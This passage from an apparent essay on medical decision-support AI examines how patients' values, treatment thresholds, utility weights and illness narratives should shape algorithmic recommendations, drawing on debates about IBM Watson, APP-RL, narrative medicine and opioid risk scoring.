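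McDougall argued that respect for autonomy requires the patient's own priorities to produce the ranking of treatments. If the patient's values come in only afterwards, when doctor and patient discuss the list, the patient is reacting to an order based on someone else's priorities. She called for "value-flexible" AI, whose ranking changes with the individual patient's goals. Engineers already practised value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, but they had mostly used it for values that a community shares. McDougall found a precedent for flexibility in an urban-planning simulation whose designers refused to favour any side in a local dispute and let each group judge the alternatives by its own values.

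In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci made three objections to McDougall's argument. First, he thought she had confused AI, which imitates human abilities, with machine learning, which performs calculations beyond them, and so had made Watson sound more menacing than it was. Second, he thought she had underestimated machine learning, which can handle far more information about a patient than an overworked oncologist can and is therefore well placed to include the patient's values. Third, he argued that Watson only gave advice, and the doctor and patient still made the decision. If a ranked list puts pressure on patients, so does a doctor's recommendation, and an algorithm might be more neutral.

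The first objection makes little difference, since a fixed ranking affects a patient in the same way whatever engineers call the software. Anyone who raises the second objection accepts much of what McDougall wanted. She was criticising the system on sale, and she agreed that a better one could take account of patients' values. In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she pointed out that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

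The distinction between advice and decisions is a stronger point, but Di Nucci himself later qualified it. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela observe in *Ethics of medical AI* that Watson supported decisions partly by producing its own list of solutions, so a clinic could give it anything from a minor role to full control. They also discuss two studies of how often Watson agreed with oncologists. An Indian study funded by IBM found agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer, and a Thai study found 83% overall. Both counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber lists. But even perfect agreement would show only that Watson matched the oncologists, who may not have chosen what their patients would have wanted.

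Di Nucci ended with the opposite worry: if the patient's views enter the calculation, the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical, and then doctor and patient couldn't responsibly rely on it. This is a good objection to software that blends evidence and values into one number, but not to software that keeps them separate. If the screen shows the forecast for each treatment alongside the effect of the patient's weights, the doctor can check the forecasts and the patient can see what her priorities changed.

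Debrabander and Mertes (2021) made the dispute more testable in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy (roughly, being able to decide in light of one's own values and an adequate grasp of the facts) and practical autonomy (being able to act on the decision). They argue that Watson might affect decisional autonomy through how it presents its results, and practical autonomy through how it produces knowledge. If the trials behind a system never recorded mental clarity, a patient could decide that clarity matters most and still have no way to find the drug that protects it.

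Debrabander and Mertes take their proposed test from research on decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that explain a choice to patients. Researchers judge these aids partly by value-congruence, meaning how well patients' choices match their stated values. The same measure could show whether patients whose doctors use a system like Watson get treatments that match their values more or less often than other patients do. That would settle much of the disagreement between McDougall and Di Nucci. Researchers have since begun to test whether AI advice responds to stated values. The measure works only if someone has recorded the patient's values before the software could influence them.

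### Setting the threshold for a biopsy

Values also affect systems that only detect disease. A program that reads mammograms can estimate the probability of cancer in each image, but someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the clinic calls the woman back for a biopsy. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that no single threshold is right for everyone. As Creel explains in Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), some patients most want to avoid missing a cancer, while others most want to stay out of hospital.

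It is easy to work out how the threshold depends on values. Let $p$ be the probability of cancer, $m$ how bad a missed cancer would be for this patient, and $b$ how bad a needless biopsy would be. Calling her back is better when $pm>(1-p)b$, which means when

$$p>\frac{b}{m+b}$$

If a patient considers a missed cancer nineteen times as bad as a needless biopsy, her threshold for having a biopsy is a 5% chance of cancer. The threshold rises to 20% if she considers it only four times as bad. A programmer who builds in one threshold sets this ratio for every patient, perhaps without noticing.

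Letting patients set their own threshold is risky, because they may not realise what the number implies under the same formula. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who is averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. The formula implies that this patient considers a needless biopsy at least nine times as bad as an undetected cancer. Few people would agree with that if asked directly, but someone who hates hospitals could easily move a slider to 90%. Patients therefore need to see the consequences of a setting, such as how many cancers it would miss among a thousand women like them.

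Birch and colleagues propose giving patients a questionnaire before the scan, modelled on those financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. One question might be whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one. Her doctor could then interpret the software's raw probability with her answers in mind. Alternatively, the software could use her answers to set a personal threshold, and the doctor would review its recommendation. Birch and colleagues oppose leaving the doctor out, partly because most of the patient advocates they surveyed wanted a human reader as well.

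They also admitted several difficulties. The wording of a questionnaire can influence the answers. Many patients haven't heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would never have harmed them, so they can't weigh its risk. A woman who usually avoids procedures may want every possible check on one occasion, so she needs a way to override her profile. And some patients have no preference, so the software needs a default, which again applies a value that somebody else chose, though only to those patients.

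Developers can compare detection programs without knowing any patient's threshold in advance. Yu and colleagues mention decision curve analysis, which calculates a program's net benefit at each threshold $p^*$ as

$$\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ the number of cancers the program flags and $FP$ the number of false alarms. The last fraction equals $b/m$, so at a threshold of 5% one false alarm cancels out a nineteenth of a detected cancer. One program may be better for cautious patients and another for patients who dislike treatment, and a curve drawn across all the thresholds would show this.

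### Asking a patient for utilities

Setting a threshold requires only knowing how bad one error is relative to the other, but a choice with many possible outcomes requires a utility for each. Economists use the standard gamble and the time trade-off to estimate the public's utilities, and both methods can also be used with a single patient. In the standard gamble, the patient states how much risk of death they would accept to escape a state of health. In the time trade-off, they state how many years of life they would give up to escape it.

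The time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different utilities for the same person's health. Suppose the student with epilepsy considers ten years with his present seizures as good as eight healthy years. His utility by the time trade-off is then 0.8. He is also very afraid of dying and would refuse any gamble on a cure with more than a 5% chance of death, so his utility by the standard gamble is 0.95. A surgeon then offers him an operation with a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death (invented figures). Its expected utility is 0.9, which is above 0.8 but below 0.95, so he should have the operation if the interviewer used the time trade-off and refuse it if the interviewer used the standard gamble.

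The gamble measures his attitude to risk as well as his attitude to seizures. The trade-off leaves out risk, but it also measures how much he cares about distant years. For an operation that might kill him, the gamble seems the better guide, because the decision itself is a gamble. For a choice between two safe drugs, a fear of death should probably not affect the numbers.

Yu and colleagues write that asking each patient directly takes a long time, that the answers depend on wording and context, and that researchers have mostly used the methods in controlled studies. A simple rating from 1 to 10 is quicker but doesn't account for uncertainty. In a discrete choice experiment, people make a series of choices between alternatives, and analysts infer their utilities from the pattern. A busy clinic needs something shorter still, so some researchers now use software to estimate a patient's priorities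 from a questionnaire.

### From a questionnaire to a course of treatment

Zhong and Wang imagined the student for their method, APP-RL, which they designed to do this over a whole course of treatment. It takes two outcomes into account at each stage, efficacy ($F$) and toxicity ($S$), with toxicity scored so that a higher number is better.

At each stage the patient answers questions about, for example, the importance of certain activities. The method treats the answers as signs of an underlying preference $h$ that nobody can observe directly. For a yes-or-no question, it assumes that

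$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha_{0}+\alpha_{1}h$$

where $\alpha_1$ measures how strongly the answer depends on the preference. The program estimates the $\alpha$ values for every question from all the patients' answers, uses them to estimate each patient's $h$, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It then converts $h$ into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, using the cumulative normal distribution. An $h$ of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an $h$ of 1 gives 0.84. The utility of the stage is

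$$U=wF+(1-w)S$$

In the student's case, let $F$ stand for seizure control and $S$ for clarity of mind. Drug A, the stronger regime, scores 0.9 for seizure control and 0.4 for clarity. Drug B scores 0.6 and 0.8. (All these scores are invented.) A has the higher utility when

$$0.9w+0.4(1-w)>0.6w+0.8(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $0.7w>0.4$, so A wins when $w$ exceeds about 0.57. If his weight is 0.4 in the city and 0.8 in the suburbs, B wins in the city by 0.72 to 0.60, and A wins in the suburbs by 0.80 to 0.64.

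Treatment now may affect what is possible later, so the program works backwards from the last stage. Suppose a period of frequent seizures makes them harder to control, so that if the student starts on B, A will later score only 0.65 for seizure control. The program first finds the best drug for the suburbs. If he began on A, he should stay on it, for a utility of 0.80. If he began on B, switching to A would give only 0.60, so he should stay on B, for 0.64. The program then adds these results to the utilities in the city. Starting on A gives 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, and starting on B gives 0.72 + 0.64 = 1.36. The program therefore recommends A in the city, even though B suits him better while he lives there.

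Looking ahead could keep the student from losing the chance to drive, but while he is in the city, he hasn't yet expressed the weight of 0.8. The method learns its early rules from past patients, including the preferences they reported at later stages, so it would override his current preferences based on what similar patients later wanted. This is close to using software to predict a patient's preferences, and the student may have good reason to object if nobody tells him about it.

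Zhong and Wang's method learns from records of treatments that doctors chose, which requires four assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the one that the same treatment would have produced if the rule had assigned it. The recorded characteristics and answers must account for everything that influenced both the treatment and its results. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Once the characteristics and answers are known, the patient's underlying preference must provide no further information about the treatment received or its effects. This last assumption fails if a patient who dreads side effects talked her doctor out of a strong drug and the questionnaire missed her dread. Another practical obstacle is that ordinary hospital records contain no such questionnaire.

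Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL only on simulated patients with simulated answers. With one stage and two treatments, it found the correct treatment for 87.1% of patients in a sample of 300 and 96.6% in a sample of 1,000. An earlier method, by Butler and colleagues, did so for 70.6% and 77.3%. With two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL found the correct treatment at both stages for between 82% and 94% of patients, compared with about 11% by chance. It did best when the correct rule was a decision tree, which is the form of rule it searches for.

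These figures don't show that the recommendation changes with the patient's preferences. In the one-stage tests, the correct treatment depended only on artificial patient characteristics, and the researchers arranged the outcomes so that it was better by a fixed amount whatever the patient preferred. The decision trees also split patients by their characteristics, so in a one-stage problem two patients with the same characteristics would get the same drug even if they had answered the questionnaire in opposite ways. The second stage responds a little more to preferences, because the tree can also use the first treatment's results, scored by the patient's own weights. The student might get a different drug after his move only because the software had a record of his address. Zhong and Wang's general formula allows a rule to use the questionnaire answers directly, so this is probably easy to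 fix, but someone would have to make the change and test it on patients who differ only in what they want.

### A drug that never wins

The weighted sum itself has a limitation. Suppose there is a third drug, C, which scores 0.72 for seizure control and 0.58 for clarity.

| Weight on seizure control | Drug A (0.9, 0.4) | Drug B (0.6, 0.8) | Drug C (0.72, 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
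| 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Drug C never comes first, wherever the slider is set, because it beats A only when $w$ is below 0.5 and beats B only when $w$ is above about 0.65. But suppose the student needs a seizure score of at least 0.7 to be allowed to drive and a clarity score of at least 0.5 to pass his exams. He would lose his degree on drug A and his licence on drug B, and only C would let him keep both.

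The weighted sum fails because it lets a gain on one outcome make up for a loss on another at a constant rate. Suppose a lottery gave the student A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Its average scores would be 0.72 for seizure control and 0.64 for clarity, at least as good as C on both, so a weighted sum can't score C above the lottery. But the student will take only one drug, and either A or B would leave one of his needs unmet.

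A defender of utilities could fix this example by changing the utility function, since Zhong and Wang say that the choice of function is flexible. If the function subtracted 0.2 for each minimum that a drug fails to meet, C would have the highest utility at every weight above about 0.06. But someone would first have to ask the student about his minimums, because a single weight between two outcomes can't express them. For future work, Zhong and Wang also suggest a method that returns every treatment that no alternative beats on all outcomes. That list would contain A, B and C, and the student could pick C himself.

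### Ordering instead of adding

Sengupta and Panda, dermatologists in Kolkata, argue in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (2026) that clinical AI should normally avoid weighted sums. They support the argument with worked examples, not a trial. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Under a non-compensatory rule, some weaknesses exclude an option however good it is otherwise. Doctors often reason this way. For example, certain danger signs send a patient to hospital no matter how reassuring everything else looks.

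The student's two minimums form a conjunctive rule, which accepts an option only if it meets every requirement. Another non-compensatory rule is lexicographic, which compares options on the most important outcome and considers the next only to break a tie. This rule would select A if he put seizures first and B if he put clarity first, so it wouldn't select C either. Minimums suit all-or-nothing needs, while weights are better for outcomes that a patient would simply like more of. The student's minimum of 0.7 for seizure control makes sense if he would lose his licence below it. If 0.7 were just a rough preference, the rule would be absurdly strict, because it would reject a drug that scored 0.69 for seizure control and 0.95 for clarity.

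Sengupta and Panda argue more generally that many medical scores are ordinal: they rank states without measuring the distance between them. A patient who rates her pain as 4 has more pain than one who rates hers as 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Any relabelling that keeps the order is then equally valid, but it can change the result of a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.6, the three epilepsy drugs score 0.70 (A), 0.68 (B) and 0.66 (C). If the clarity scores of 0.4, 0.58 and 0.8 become 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, their order stays the same, but the utilities become 0.66, 0.68 and 0.71, which reverses the ranking and puts C first. C's earlier failure to rank first depended on distances that a symptom questionnaire may not be able to measure.

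Errors in the estimates are a further source of instability. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in utility between the better treatment and the worse one. If the error in estimating it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of recommending the worse treatment is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a weight of 0.6, A leads B by only 0.02. With a $\sigma$ of 0.05, the software would recommend the wrong drug of the two about 34% of the time. At a weight of 0.9 the lead is 0.23, and the risk is negligible. Sengupta and Panda would have the software report a near-tie as a tie and tell the patient which preference would decide it.

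They illustrate their approach with a patient who has severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and a low income. A weighted score might recommend a biologic, an expensive modern drug, because its benefits outweigh its price in the total, even though he can't afford it. It might also recommend methotrexate, which can damage the liver, because several small conveniences together outweigh that danger. Their system would first remove treatments he can't afford, then those in a worse safety class than an available alternative. It would ask about his preferences only if several treatments remained.

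This order protects him from absurd recommendations, but it brings back McDougall's complaint, because others have put safety above everything else before anyone asks the patient what he wants. Sengupta and Panda's formula keeps only treatments in the safest remaining class, so a single low-risk option would eliminate a moderate-risk one that worked far better. A patient whose skin disease is ruining his life might gladly accept that risk. Sengupta and Panda do warn that such rules can become too conservative. The student's case suggests letting the patient set the minimums wherever they are matters of value, and keeping fixed rules for options that are impossible or that no reasonable person would choose.

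### Values that patients form in conversation

A patient can give weights or minimums only if she has something definite to report. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four views of the doctor's role, which differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values. In the paternalistic model, the doctor decides what is best and encourages the patient to agree. In the informative model, the patient already knows what she values, so the doctor supplies facts and carries out her choice. In the interpretive model, her values are unclear or in conflict, and the doctor helps her work out what they are. In the deliberative model, which the Emanuels preferred, the doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth having, and may try to persuade her but not coerce her.

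Watson's fixed ranking fits the paternalistic model, since someone other than the patient chose the goal. A system that asks the patient how much weight to give an outcome, then calculates the best treatment, follows the informative model and is an improvement for patients with settled values. A retired pianist who would accept almost any side effect except numb fingers doesn't need help working out her priorities, and a system that lets her state them will serve her better than one that maximises survival.

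Someone who learned last week that she has cancer may never have thought about whether she would give up three months of life for less nausea. Sengupta and Panda cite evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar. If so, the standard gamble sometimes measures a preference that the patient forms during the interview, partly in response to the interviewer's wording. Her preference may change again as she gets used to her illness.

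The interpretive and deliberative models allow for this, because patients arrive at their values by talking. A doctor might ask the student why he wants to drive and learn that he is ashamed to depend on his parents. She might tell him about patients who gave up driving and found other ways to be independent. He could leave with a different priority, which would be no less his own than the first. Quill's discussions with Diane, his leukaemia patient, were at least as important as her initial refusal, even though she didn't change her mind.

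Defenders of weights can reasonably reply that a patient can start with a rough weight, see which treatment it favours, talk about it and revise it. The patient and doctor can also use the calculation to decide what to discuss. The student and his doctor only need to know whether his weight is above 0.57, not its exact value. A weight above 0.57 means he would give up at least four points of clarity for three points of seizure control. If every weight he finds plausible lies between 0.65 and 0.9, A beats B throughout, and they don't need to narrow the range. If the range runs from 0.5 to 0.65, the choice depends on something he hasn't decided yet, and it is worth spending the rest of the appointment on it. McDougall hoped for something similar when she suggested that AI could prompt doctors and patients to discuss the goals of treatment.

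This reply largely answers the objection from the interpretive model, provided that the conversation takes place. A questionnaire in the waiting room would be cheaper, and a clinic could easily treat its result as final. The deliberative model presents a harder problem, because if a doctor persuades the student to care more about seizures, the software receives the same weight of 0.8 whether the doctor gave good advice or applied pressure. Recording the weight before and after the conversation would at least show the change.

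The weight also doesn't show why the patient chose it. One patient might put 0.8 on seizure control because he drives his sick mother to hospital, and another because a seizure at work humiliated him. The software would give both drug A, though a different employer might help the second patient more than a stronger drug would. Their doctor could learn these reasons by asking, but she would need to write them down for the next doctor to know them too.

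## The case that an illness story cannot be reduced to scores

On the third position, a note explaining that a patient drives his sick mother to hospital matters more than the numerical weight he gives to seizure control, because nobody can tell what the number means without knowing something of his life. The note would seem optional if software needed only the weight. Defenders of the third position draw on narrative medicine, which teaches clinicians to listen to patients' stories and interpret them, and on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as it is for the person who has it.

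### Illness and disease

In *The Illness Narratives* (1988), the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman draws the basic distinction between disease and illness. Disease is the problem as a practitioner sees it, such as a blocked artery. Illness is what the sick person and their family live with, including the symptoms, the fear and the stairs they can no longer climb. Kleinman considers turning illness into disease a great success when a doctor traces chest pain to a treatable pneumonia. He considers it a failure when a doctor prescribes drugs for chronic heart disease but never learns of the patient's fear, impotence and money troubles.

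Illness and disease don't always match. *Culture, Illness, and Care*, an earlier paper by Kleinman and two colleagues, observed that similar damage to an organ can produce very different reports of pain, and that half of visits to doctors are for complaints with no identifiable biological cause. Kleinman had noticed the gap as a student, when he got to know an elderly woman who had caught syphilis from a soldier in the First World War. His training had taught him about the damage to her heart and blood vessels, but not to ask about the stigma, which had affected her relations with her family and with men and left her isolated.

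Kleinman argued that in chronic illness, symptoms absorb meaning from the person's life until the illness and the life history are hard to separate. He wrote that symptom scales quantify disability but "about suffering they are silent", and that adding a few questions wouldn't help. He wanted researchers to use the methods of biography, history, ethnography and psychotherapy. Part of this criticism is out of date, since patients now help to write many questionnaires and some measures let them choose the topics. But even an individualised questionnaire records only how much an area of life matters and how well it is going, without the reasons for either.

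Rita Charon, a doctor at Columbia University, wrote in *Narrative Medicine* (2001) that clinicians need narrative competence, the ability to "acknowledge, absorb, interpret, and act on the stories and plights of others". Her example is Ms Lambert, a 33-year-old woman with Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited condition that has put her in a wheelchair and is weakening her arms. Her mother, grandmother and three of her four siblings have it too. At a routine visit, the doctor asks about her seven-year-old son, Phillip, who has always been healthy. Ms Lambert replies that his feet have begun to flop when he runs, which she recognises as the disease before any test confirms it.

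Ms Lambert's own muscles may be no weaker than at her last visit, so her mobility score could be the same. But she now also sees in her disease what may happen to her son. Charon contrasts scientific knowledge, which should be the same whoever makes the observation, with narrative knowledge, which is one person's understanding of another's particular situation. She thought that doctors without narrative knowledge would miss diagnoses, order unfocused tests and lose patients' trust. She listed the idea that doctors who have it treat patients more effectively among the "hypotheses to be tested".

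The sociologist Arthur Frank, who had a heart attack and then cancer around the age of forty, wrote about the same need from the patient's side in *The Wounded Storyteller* (1995). Serious illness ruins the story a person had been living by, including the future they expected, and Frank thought that ill people tell stories partly to work out where they are now. He complained of "narrative surrender", in which a patient who accepts medical treatment also comes to describe her life in medical terms, so that when a friend asks how she is, she answers with her latest scan results. If Frank is right, medicine may already have shaped what a patient says, even when her words are recorded faithfully.

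Havi Carel, a philosopher with a rare and serious lung disease, uses phenomenology in *Illness* (2008) to distinguish the body as an object, which a doctor can examine and measure, from the lived body, through which a person deals with the world. A breathing test measures how much air her lungs can move, but it doesn't capture how her town has changed for her, now that a hill she once climbed without noticing is an obstacle to plan around. Carel also argues that people can find happiness within illness by adapting to it. A falling test result therefore doesn't show that her life is going worse by the same amount.

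### From a life to a score

These writers support an argument with four steps:

1. What a symptom or event means to a patient depends on its place in their life, including what came before it and what they expect to follow.
2. A score depends only on the answers to set questions, so it leaves that place out.
3. Two patients can therefore have the same score and be faring quite differently.
4. Sometimes this difference should change what their doctors recommend.

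If all four steps are right, no rule that chooses treatment from the score alone can be right for everyone. Let $r$ be such a rule, and suppose two patients have the same score, $s_1=s_2$. Then $r(s_1)=r(s_2)$, so both get the same recommendation. If they need different treatments, the rule is wrong for at least one of them.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the difference between a patient's story and a score should sometimes change the recommendation. Every measurement leaves something out. A thermometer reading omits the patient's childhood, which doesn't matter because it has no bearing on whether to treat a fever. Defenders of narrative therefore have to show that what a score omits can affect the choice.

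Suppose two women have the same knee pain score on the KOOS questionnaire. One injured her knee in the car crash that killed her sister, and hospitals still frighten her. The other fell on a mountain she had wanted to climb since she was a girl, and she means to go back. Surgery followed by months of exercises may suit the climber. If a surgeon who didn't know about the crash offered the first woman the same plan, she might cancel the operation, or have it and never come to physiotherapy. She might do better if someone helped her with the fear first.

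*An Electronically Delivered Person-Centered Narrative Intervention for Persons Receiving Palliative Care* (Coats, Shive and colleagues, 2023) reports the case of a man in hospital who was refusing to cooperate and wanted to leave against medical advice before an operation. Staff called an ethics consultation, where someone read out his story, which had been collected in an earlier research project. The staff then understood that he wanted to see his two daughters, who lived in another state, before he had surgery. Another patient might have made the same demand because he was afraid of the anaesthetic. If staff had seen only "non-compliant" on both men's charts, they could not have known that one needed a visit from his family and the other needed to talk to an anaesthetist.

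A software designer could propose adding a question to the admission form: "Is there anyone you need to see before your operation?" That would work for this man, and designers can always add a question once a difference is known. It is harder to know what to ask the next patient, whose reason may be a dog left alone in a flat or a promise to a dying friend. A person listening to a story can follow up something that nobody expected. So the claim that stories are irreducible is most convincing when it is about what designers can specify in advance. Some defenders, probably including Kleinman, also hold that no set of numbers could express what suffering means. That is much harder to prove, and the argument about treatment doesn't depend on it.

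### Fixed questions and changing interpretations

The philosopher Leah McClimans has examined a related problem in the questionnaires themselves. To compare patients, researchers need everyone to answer the same questions. But patients interpret the questions in light of their own lives, and this variety is part of what researchers set out to learn. In *Understanding Patients' Voices*, a review of McClimans's book *Patient-Centred Measurement* (2024), Walker writes that medicine has to standardise patients' perspectives to use them, but that standardising makes it harder to capture how they vary.

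One of McClimans's examples comes from cataract surgery in Winnipeg, where patients on the waiting list filled in a questionnaire about how hard they found visual tasks such as driving and watching television. The ophthalmologist Lorne Bellan studied 149 who had the best possible score of 100, meaning they reported no difficulty. When he asked why they were having surgery, 108 described symptoms that the questionnaire didn't cover, 28 were following their doctor's advice, and 13 had no symptoms. Of the 105 who had had surgery by the follow-up, 75% felt that their vision had markedly improved. Bellan had no comparison group, and people who have just had an operation may be inclined to think it worked. Even so, software that ranked the waiting list by this score would have put all 149 at the bottom.

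McClimans explains such failures using a distinction from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. An examiner already knows the answer to an exam question, so the candidate can't show that the question was a bad one. Someone asking a genuine question doesn't know the answer, and may learn from the reply that they should have asked something else. Researchers admit that they only partly understand what quality of life is. McClimans argues that they should therefore treat their questions as genuine, although a standardised form fixes each question's meaning in advance.

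Patients' interpretations also change over time. At the start of chemotherapy, a man with lung cancer said that he was limited "quite a bit" in his hobbies because he found gardening very difficult. Four weeks later he had given up gardening and was reading instead, and he answered "a little". The researchers who interviewed him concluded that nothing had really improved. McClimans thinks they concluded this too quickly. The patient may have been fooling himself, or he may have found that he loved reading, and only asking him more questions would show which.

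McClimans's answer to the puzzle is to keep the questionnaires but never regard them as finished. Patients should help to decide what they measure. Walker gives the example of epilepsy, where clinicians wrote questionnaires about physical functioning, employment and seizure frequency, but people with epilepsy turned out to be more concerned about stigma and privacy. Once a questionnaire is written, researchers should keep talking to patients about what their answers mean and revise the questions in response. In this dialogue, a patient's claims, like an expert's, may be true but are open to challenge. McClimans is therefore less opposed to measurement than Kleinman was.

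Her proposal would be awkward for machine learning. A model trained on ten years of scores depends on a 60 having meant the same thing throughout, and each revision of the questionnaire makes that less likely. Designers could link the old and new versions by keeping some questions the same, as test-makers do. They would still have to retrain and recheck the model, which would cost more than keeping a fixed target.

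Keith Meadows (2021), in *Interpreting Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, develops the criticism with examples from diabetes. He has designed such measures himself. One distress questionnaire includes an item about feeling "angry, scared and/or depressed" at the thought of living with diabetes. A patient told him that she had skipped it because she was never angry or scared and only occasionally a bit depressed. She also felt that the questionnaire's negative tone didn't reflect her experience. Another item is about whether diabetes takes up too much of the person's mental and physical energy. A patient who had also had cancer and a heart attack couldn't say, because he blamed those for his physical problems and considered the diabetes less serious.

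Rewriting the items could fix some of these problems. Splitting "angry, scared and/or depressed" into three questions would have helped the woman who skipped it. The man's problem is harder to fix, because he would have to divide his tiredness among three illnesses, and he doesn't experience it in parts. Meadows also objects to assuming that the same things matter to everyone. A different diabetes questionnaire asks patients whether they can have the holidays they would like, which is of little use to someone who doesn't care about holidays but is constantly afraid of low blood sugar.

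Meadows proposes that patients write or tell a story alongside their score. A researcher would then move back and forth between the story's details and the whole, revising their first understanding. Philosophers call this kind of interpretation hermeneutics, and Meadows relies on Gadamer's account of it. Meadows accepts that this approach is less efficient and means smaller samples. He gives only a few patients' comments and doesn't show how often such misunderstandings change a score enough to matter, so his article is better evidence that they happen than that they are common.

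### Credibility and opioid risk scores

A patient can also tell a clear, relevant story that nobody believes. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone as a knower. She distinguished testimonial injustice, where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, from hermeneutical injustice, where a society lacks the concepts a person needs to understand or explain an experience. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, for example, a woman might struggle to explain what was wrong at work.

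Carel and the philosopher Ian James Kidd applied these ideas to health care. Patients can suffer testimonial injustice when staff assume that illness has made them too anxious or emotional to be reliable. They can suffer hermeneutical injustice when medical language cannot express what they are trying to describe. A doctor's doubt is unjust only when it gives patients less credit than the evidence warrants, since patients are sometimes confused or mistaken.

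In 2023 the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi extended the argument to automated opioid risk scores. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and commercial software uses these records to estimate a patient's risk of misuse or overdose. Doctors and pharmacists can see the score when a patient asks for pain relief. Pozzi argues that the software determines what counts as a sign of addiction, although neither patient nor doctor can fully examine how it reached its result. She calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". A patient who says she needs the drug for pain may find that her account is given less weight than the score, which she can't challenge because she isn't shown how it was calculated.

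The journalist Maia Szalavitz described such a case in *Wired* in 2021. A woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb, lost access to opioids after software gave her a high risk score. The score was probably high because vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her dogs and the database listed those prescriptions under her name. A pharmacist could have cleared this up by asking her about the prescriptions, but a high score also made her answers less likely to be believed.

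Overdoses kill people, and some patients mislead doctors to get opioids, so prescription records are reasonable evidence for doctors to consult. Pozzi's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often the scores override an honest patient. It applies most strongly to a clinic that treats a high score as conclusive. The danger is much smaller if staff have to tell the patient about the score and ask for and record the patient's explanation, because the patient can then correct how others interpret the data.

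### Who interprets the story?

Collecting stories doesn't guarantee that kind of correction. Iain Armstrong of the Pulmonary Hypertension Association UK and the sociologist Peter Winter discuss this problem in *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* (2026). Pulmonary hypertension is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors can measure it in great detail, but patients also have experiences that are harder to code, such as waking at night afraid that they can't breathe.

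Armstrong and Winter call measurement indispensable. They praise emPHasis-10, a short questionnaire whose makers began by interviewing people with the disease and included topics such as confidence, independence and effects on the family. They also want hospitals to keep diaries and free-text answers. But they warn that if patients have no say in which questions matter, how others interpret their stories and what happens as a result, analysing the stories becomes "just another extractive layer". For example, a hospital could sort thousands of diaries by theme and use the results to reduce missed appointments, while the patients might never learn what it had concluded about them.

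Armstrong and Winter give the example of a system that labels distress as "non-compliance". The man who wanted to see his daughters could easily have received this label. More text in his record wouldn't have helped if software had summarised it under the same label. People helped him by hearing his reasons and reconsidering what they thought of him.

Charon found that showing patients her own writing had a similar effect. In *A clearing for narrative practice*, a 2016 profile, she recalls a woman who read what Charon had written about her and told her that it left out that her uncle had raped her as she was growing up. Charon thought that she might not have learned this for years, if ever, had she not shared the writing. A score gives a patient little to correct in this way, since she can change an answer but the score makes no connections for her to dispute.

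### People who don't live by stories

The philosopher Galen Strawson, in "Against Narrativity" (2004), rejected two claims that writers on narrative often conflate. The psychological claim is that everyone experiences life as a story, and the ethical claim is that people should, because a good life requires it. Some people, whom Strawson called Episodic, have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the future. He counted himself among them and saw nothing wrong with his life.

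Angela Woods, a scholar of the medical humanities, applied Strawson's argument to her field in "The limits of narrative" (2011). She warned colleagues against assuming that people are naturally narrative, and encouraged them to look beyond stories to other ways of expressing illness. Kleinman's own anthropology contains evidence that people can communicate how ill they feel without telling a story. He reports that sick people in the Sepik region of New Guinea withdrew from others, refused food and covered themselves in ashes and dirt.

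These objections defeat the claim that every patient has a story to tell, and they count against advising patients to tell one for their own good. A weaker form of the argument about scores can still hold. An Episodic patient with a bad knee still has things she wants to do this week and reasons for doing them, and a score omits these too. Carel's account of the lived body helps here because it describes how the world appears to an ill person now, without requiring them to connect the present to their childhood. A doctor could ask "What is this stopping you from doing?" and learn what she needs without a biography.

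Some patients can't give an account of their illness. A person on a ventilator may be unconscious, and a stroke can take away speech. Families can help, but then the story is theirs, and they may disagree. Frank described a less obvious case, which he called the chaos narrative, in which troubles come so fast that the person can't put them in order. If care improves only for patients who tell a coherent story, people in this state will miss out on better care, although they may need it most.

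Other patients would rather not tell their stories. A man who wants antibiotics for an infected cut shouldn't have to tell his doctor about his marriage. Stories also reveal more than scores do, and many people can read a health record. The woman who told Charon about her uncle might not have wanted a dentist or an insurer to know. Patients therefore need to be able to refuse, and to choose who sees what they say, without losing any ordinary care.

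### Comparing patients fairly

A surgeon with one free slot and two patients in pain needs a way to compare them. If she relies on their stories, the more eloquent patient has an advantage, as does the one whose life most resembles her own. Kleinman himself noted that people differ in how skilfully they describe distress, and that those with unequal power try to persuade others that they need help. Standard questions reduce these advantages but don't remove them, because people also differ in how they use a scale.

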